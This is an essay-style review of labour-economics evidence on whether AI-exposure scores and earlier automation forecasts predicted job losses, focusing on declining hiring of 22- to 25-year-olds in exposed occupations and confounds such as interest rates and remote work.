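A forecast can correctly predict where people use AI but not which jobs shrink, because a firm that automates part of a job may keep the worker. Economists compared job forecasts with later employment well before ChatGPT, and those older forecasts did not do very well.

### Offshoring, government projections and Frey and Osborne

In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were offshorable, meaning that firms could move the work abroad. A decade later, Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) found that most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate, according to Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic. Like an exposure score, Blinder's estimate described what firms could do with the work, so a job could count as offshorable even if no firm ever moved it.

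The US government publishes ten-year employment projections for every occupation. *How predictable is job destruction?* (Massenkoff, 2025) found that these projections usually got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. Exposure scores should also be judged by how much they improve on past trends. For example, the number of telephone operators was already falling in 2013, so correctly predicting a further decline is little evidence that a score is useful.

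This record also weakens one argument for Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory report that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the government projects 0.6 points less job growth between 2024 and 2034, while the scores of Eloundou and colleagues show no such relationship. But this compares one forecast with another, and the government's projections have been barely more accurate than extending a trend line.

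Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings are now old enough to test. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, matched 70 of the rated occupations to employment and pay data for 2019 and 2024. The medians in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for individual occupations.

| Rated risk of automation | Occupations | Number that lost jobs | Average change in employment (%) | Median change in employment (%) | Average change in pay (%) |
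|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | 21 | −3 | −3.5 | +26 |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6 | −7.5 | +21 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | 8 | +8 | +0.5 | +22 |

Low-risk occupations did better on average, as the forecast implied, but half of them still lost jobs. High-risk occupations did slightly better than moderate ones, but only because the number of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent and the average counts every occupation equally. Without that occupation, the high-risk average would be −6 percent, the same as the moderate group's.

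Some individual ratings look very accurate. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation, and their number fell by 51 percent. The number of switchboard operators, rated 0.96, fell by 47 percent. But the number of drivers of forklifts and other industrial trucks, rated 0.93, grew by 28 percent.

The test is also narrow. It covers 70 occupations, a tenth of those Frey and Osborne rated. They are not a random sample, because they come from lists of the occupations with the highest and lowest scores in Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot data. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period. We can say only that the ratings weakly separated low-risk jobs from the rest and did not order the rest.

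Broady and colleagues ran the same comparison with the Copilot scores. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4 percent in the highest-scoring occupations and fell by about 1 percent in the lowest-scoring ones. Using high scores to forecast job loss would therefore have ranked these two groups in the wrong order, at least up to 2024.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Comparisons like these can't separate AI from everything else that happened to office workers and roofers in the same years. Most studies of generative AI therefore use difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed for exposed workers, then subtract how much it changed for less exposed workers over the same period:

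$$\text{estimate} = (Y^{E}_{\text{after}} - Y^{E}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{U}_{\text{after}} - Y^{U}_{\text{before}})$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, such as the unemployment rate, $E$ is the exposed group and $U$ is the less exposed one. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

In *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 study from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, Eckhardt and Goldschlag divided workers into fifths using Felten and colleagues' exposure scores. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Taken literally, the resulting estimate of −0.64 points (0.30 − 0.94) means that exposure to AI protected people from unemployment.

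That reading assumes the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, but such groups rarely do. Dominski and colleagues report that in the spring of 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations whose AI exposure would later rise least, and by only about 5 points in the quarter where it would rise most. Exposed workers have more education and more often work at a desk, which protects them in some downturns and may hurt them in others. Researchers test the assumption by running the same comparison on years before the technology existed. If they find an "effect" there too, something other than AI is producing it.

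Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked for displaced workers who would not show up as unemployed. Highly exposed workers were not leaving the labor force more often, nor were they switching to less exposed occupations. The results were similar across five exposure measures, except that two, both built from language models' ratings, showed small relative rises in unemployment of 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Small effects like these deserve caution because estimates can change sign depending on which model does the rating.

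Massenkoff and McCrory repeated the exercise in March 2026, using observed exposure and the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the exposed workers had risen slightly relative to the others, but they could not distinguish the change from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore have detected a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double unemployment among the most exposed from 3 to 6 percent, but not a loss of one job in 200.

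### Workers aged 22 to 25

The strongest evidence that exposure scores identified the jobs that changed comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

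Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs therefore ended 19 percent below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent. Earlier versions of the paper reported shortfalls of 13 and then 16 percent, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. With the same calculation for both dates, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

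Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed work as elsewhere. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar drop in hiring in the household survey. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds starting a job in a highly exposed occupation was 14 percent lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers.

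Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, but the gap shrinks to 9 points after they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a second check, on a shorter panel of firms, it drops from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to say which figure is better. The smaller one is better if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, but if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for the share of graduates removes part of the effect being measured.

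The other check compares ADP's clients with the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree most for education, health and public administration. The direction may well be the same nationally, but the 19 percent figure is too large to apply to the whole economy.

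### Which young workers, and which jobs

Dominski and colleagues used the nationally representative household survey up to June 2026 and measured how much each occupation's exposure rose as AI moved from early machine learning to agents. They compared occupations one standard deviation apart on this measure, which is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent more in the occupation with the larger rise. In the same test on the years before generative AI, the difference was less than 1 percent and indistinguishable from zero. Over the same three years, total employment fell by about 2 percent more in the occupation with the larger rise. That difference was also indistinguishable from zero, and it is about what the loss of young workers alone would produce, since they make up a quarter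 of the workforce.

The decline was concentrated among young people without a college degree, and much of it came from office and administrative work, especially customer service. Office work employs 13 percent of young workers but accounts for 42 percent of the estimated decline. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose the most, account for 2 percent.

The exposure scores correctly put desk work ahead of manual work, but within desk work the largest rise in exposure did not bring the largest loss of young workers. Frey and Osborne's forecast that office support would be among the first jobs to go fits this comparison fairly well. About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with small rises in exposure, such as nursing, which gained or at least kept young workers.

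Three-year comparisons that end in 2025 show a decline of 3 to 5 percent, and only those that end in the first half of 2026 show 8 percent. AI agents came into wide use at about that time, but two quarters are too few to separate their effect from that of other events in early 2026.

### Trouble that started before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) dispute that the decline in exposed jobs began with ChatGPT. They used state unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits in each month from 2015 to late 2025. The risk for exposed groups began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and leveled off after the release. They also analyzed more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that students who graduated from 2021 onward entered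 exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, with the gaps opening before late 2022.

Frank and colleagues think other forces, including higher interest rates, explain much of this. US rates began rising in March 2022, and as they rose, the gap in unemployment risk between exposed and less exposed groups closed. A model that left out this relationship showed a large "ChatGPT effect", but when they included it, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. A difference-in-differences study that uses November 2022 as its start date could therefore attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI.

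Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier but argue that this can't account for all of the decline. Among young workers, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others during the pandemic and had lost that advantage by November 2022. If the fall had been only a correction, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points, even while interest rates leveled off and then fell. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also left their estimate unchanged.

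The two studies measure different people, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so those records don't show when a firm stops hiring beginners. The LinkedIn evidence is harder to reconcile with an AI explanation, because it covers new graduates and the change it shows starts too early.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline among young workers. It spread through many of the same occupations, and firms may be less willing to train beginners who work from home. Dominski and colleagues found that accounting for how common remote work was in each occupation removed up to half of the decline, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it removed little.

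Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when a new class was searching for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. It also did not rise significantly when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking. These results and those of Dominski and colleagues can both be true, because Dominski and colleagues place most of the decline among people without degrees.

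### Evidence from outside the United States, and pay

Danish research suggests that slow adoption doesn't explain every missing effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of workers to administrative records. According to Frank and colleagues, a second wave of Danish data shows nearly universal chatbot use in workplaces that support it, but no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users earned different amounts, but they already did before ChatGPT existed, so simply comparing the two groups would have wrongly attributed the difference to AI.

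Other Nordic studies of young workers also find little decline, according to Dominski and colleagues. But *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites Swedish research that found one. It also cites a study of 110 economies, which found that online job postings fell in more exposed occupations relative to others after ChatGPT's release.

Pay has moved less than employment. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that the average logarithm of hourly wages rose by 0.248 after ChatGPT in the most exposed quarter of occupations and by 0.213 in the least exposed, so pay rose about 3.5 percent more in exposed jobs. However, the share of workers under 30 fell in the exposed group and rose slightly in the other. Young workers earn less, so average pay can rise because firms hire fewer of them. When Dominski and colleagues compared similar workers, they found no change in pay.

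Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found little difference in base salaries. Their data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could have missed some adjustment in pay.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that exposure scores roughly identify the occupations that young people in the United States are now less likely to enter, but the scores have not identified occupations that are losing jobs overall. The decline in young people's entry into exposed occupations has become more pronounced over the past year, so a temporary correction is less likely to be the whole explanation. It is still unclear how much of the decline AI caused, and I would not rely on any single percentage.

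### Why a forecast of job loss can miss

When a job doesn't shrink as forecast, the forecast may have ranked its tasks wrongly, or it may have been wrong about cost or adoption. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 0.90 probability of automation, but the number of roofers grew by 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. We can't tell from employment figures alone whether machines still can't lay a roof or can but cost too much. If tests showed that they can't, the forecast ranked the task too early. If tests showed that they can, the error was about cost or adoption.

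Slow adoption was a reasonable explanation in 2025, when Eckhardt and Goldschlag reported that only about 9 percent of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services. It is a weaker explanation in places like Denmark, where workers use chatbots routinely but their earnings haven't changed.

Rising demand can also hide automation. If AI halves the labor needed for each piece of software but customers buy twice as much, programmers' total hours stay the same. This might be why computer occupations contribute so little to the decline among young workers, but none of these studies measured demand for their output, so this is a guess.

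New work is even harder to identify because exposure scores rate a fixed list of existing tasks. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment between late 2022 and early 2026, but new workplaces added more jobs than that. The losses were slightly larger in industries more exposed to language models, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper notes that payroll data would look the same at this stage whether AI had no effect or was still spreading. Payroll totals also don't show whether the new workplaces do new kinds of work or the same kinds as the old ones.

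Finally, even if the ranking is right, jobs may have changed for reasons other than AI. The pandemic, interest rates and remote work all affected exposed occupations differently from others, so they can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. For example, if higher interest rates had reduced clerical hiring, the fall would have counted in favor of every exposure score.

### What job counts can show about the order of tasks

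Payroll records can't show which of a worker's tasks was automated first. Suppose an office's clerks spend 20 hours a week on invoices and 20 on filing, and the firm automates one of the two. Whichever task it was, payroll hours will fall by 20, or stay the same if the clerks take on other work. Similarly, the estimated fall in job openings in occupations that scored high on the RL Feasibility Index can't show which tasks were automated first, even if the estimate is accurate.

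Surveys of firms suggest that much automation does not change headcount. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite surveys in which about 27 percent of firms using AI said it had replaced tasks that workers used to do, while roughly 95 percent of firms reported no net effect on employment. A forecaster who relied on job losses to identify the tasks AI had taken over would miss most of these cases.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in employment with Anthropic's records, which classify conversations as automating or augmenting a task. Employment of young workers grew about 10 percent less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with the employment of young workers and a small positive one for those over 40. This fits the idea that firms stop hiring beginners where AI takes over whole tasks. However, the people holding those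 conversations may not work in the occupations the tasks belong to.

They also divided occupations by the knowledge they require. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where the work relies on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better where the work relies on tacit knowledge. Frequency ordering would predict this direction, because models learn from what people write down. But the measure of codified knowledge is based largely on the education a job requires, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of college graduates. The measure also does not capture how often a particular skill appears in training text.

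The age pattern may be the best evidence in job data of which tasks AI automates first. If firms usually give beginners the simpler, easily checked tasks, and then hire fewer beginners while keeping everyone else, those tasks were probably among the first automated. Confirming this would require knowing who does which tasks within an occupation, but O\*NET has only one task list per occupation, covering beginners and experienced workers together. Surveying the same workplaces every year about which tasks people still do, and how long they spend on them, would answer the question far more directly than additional employment data.
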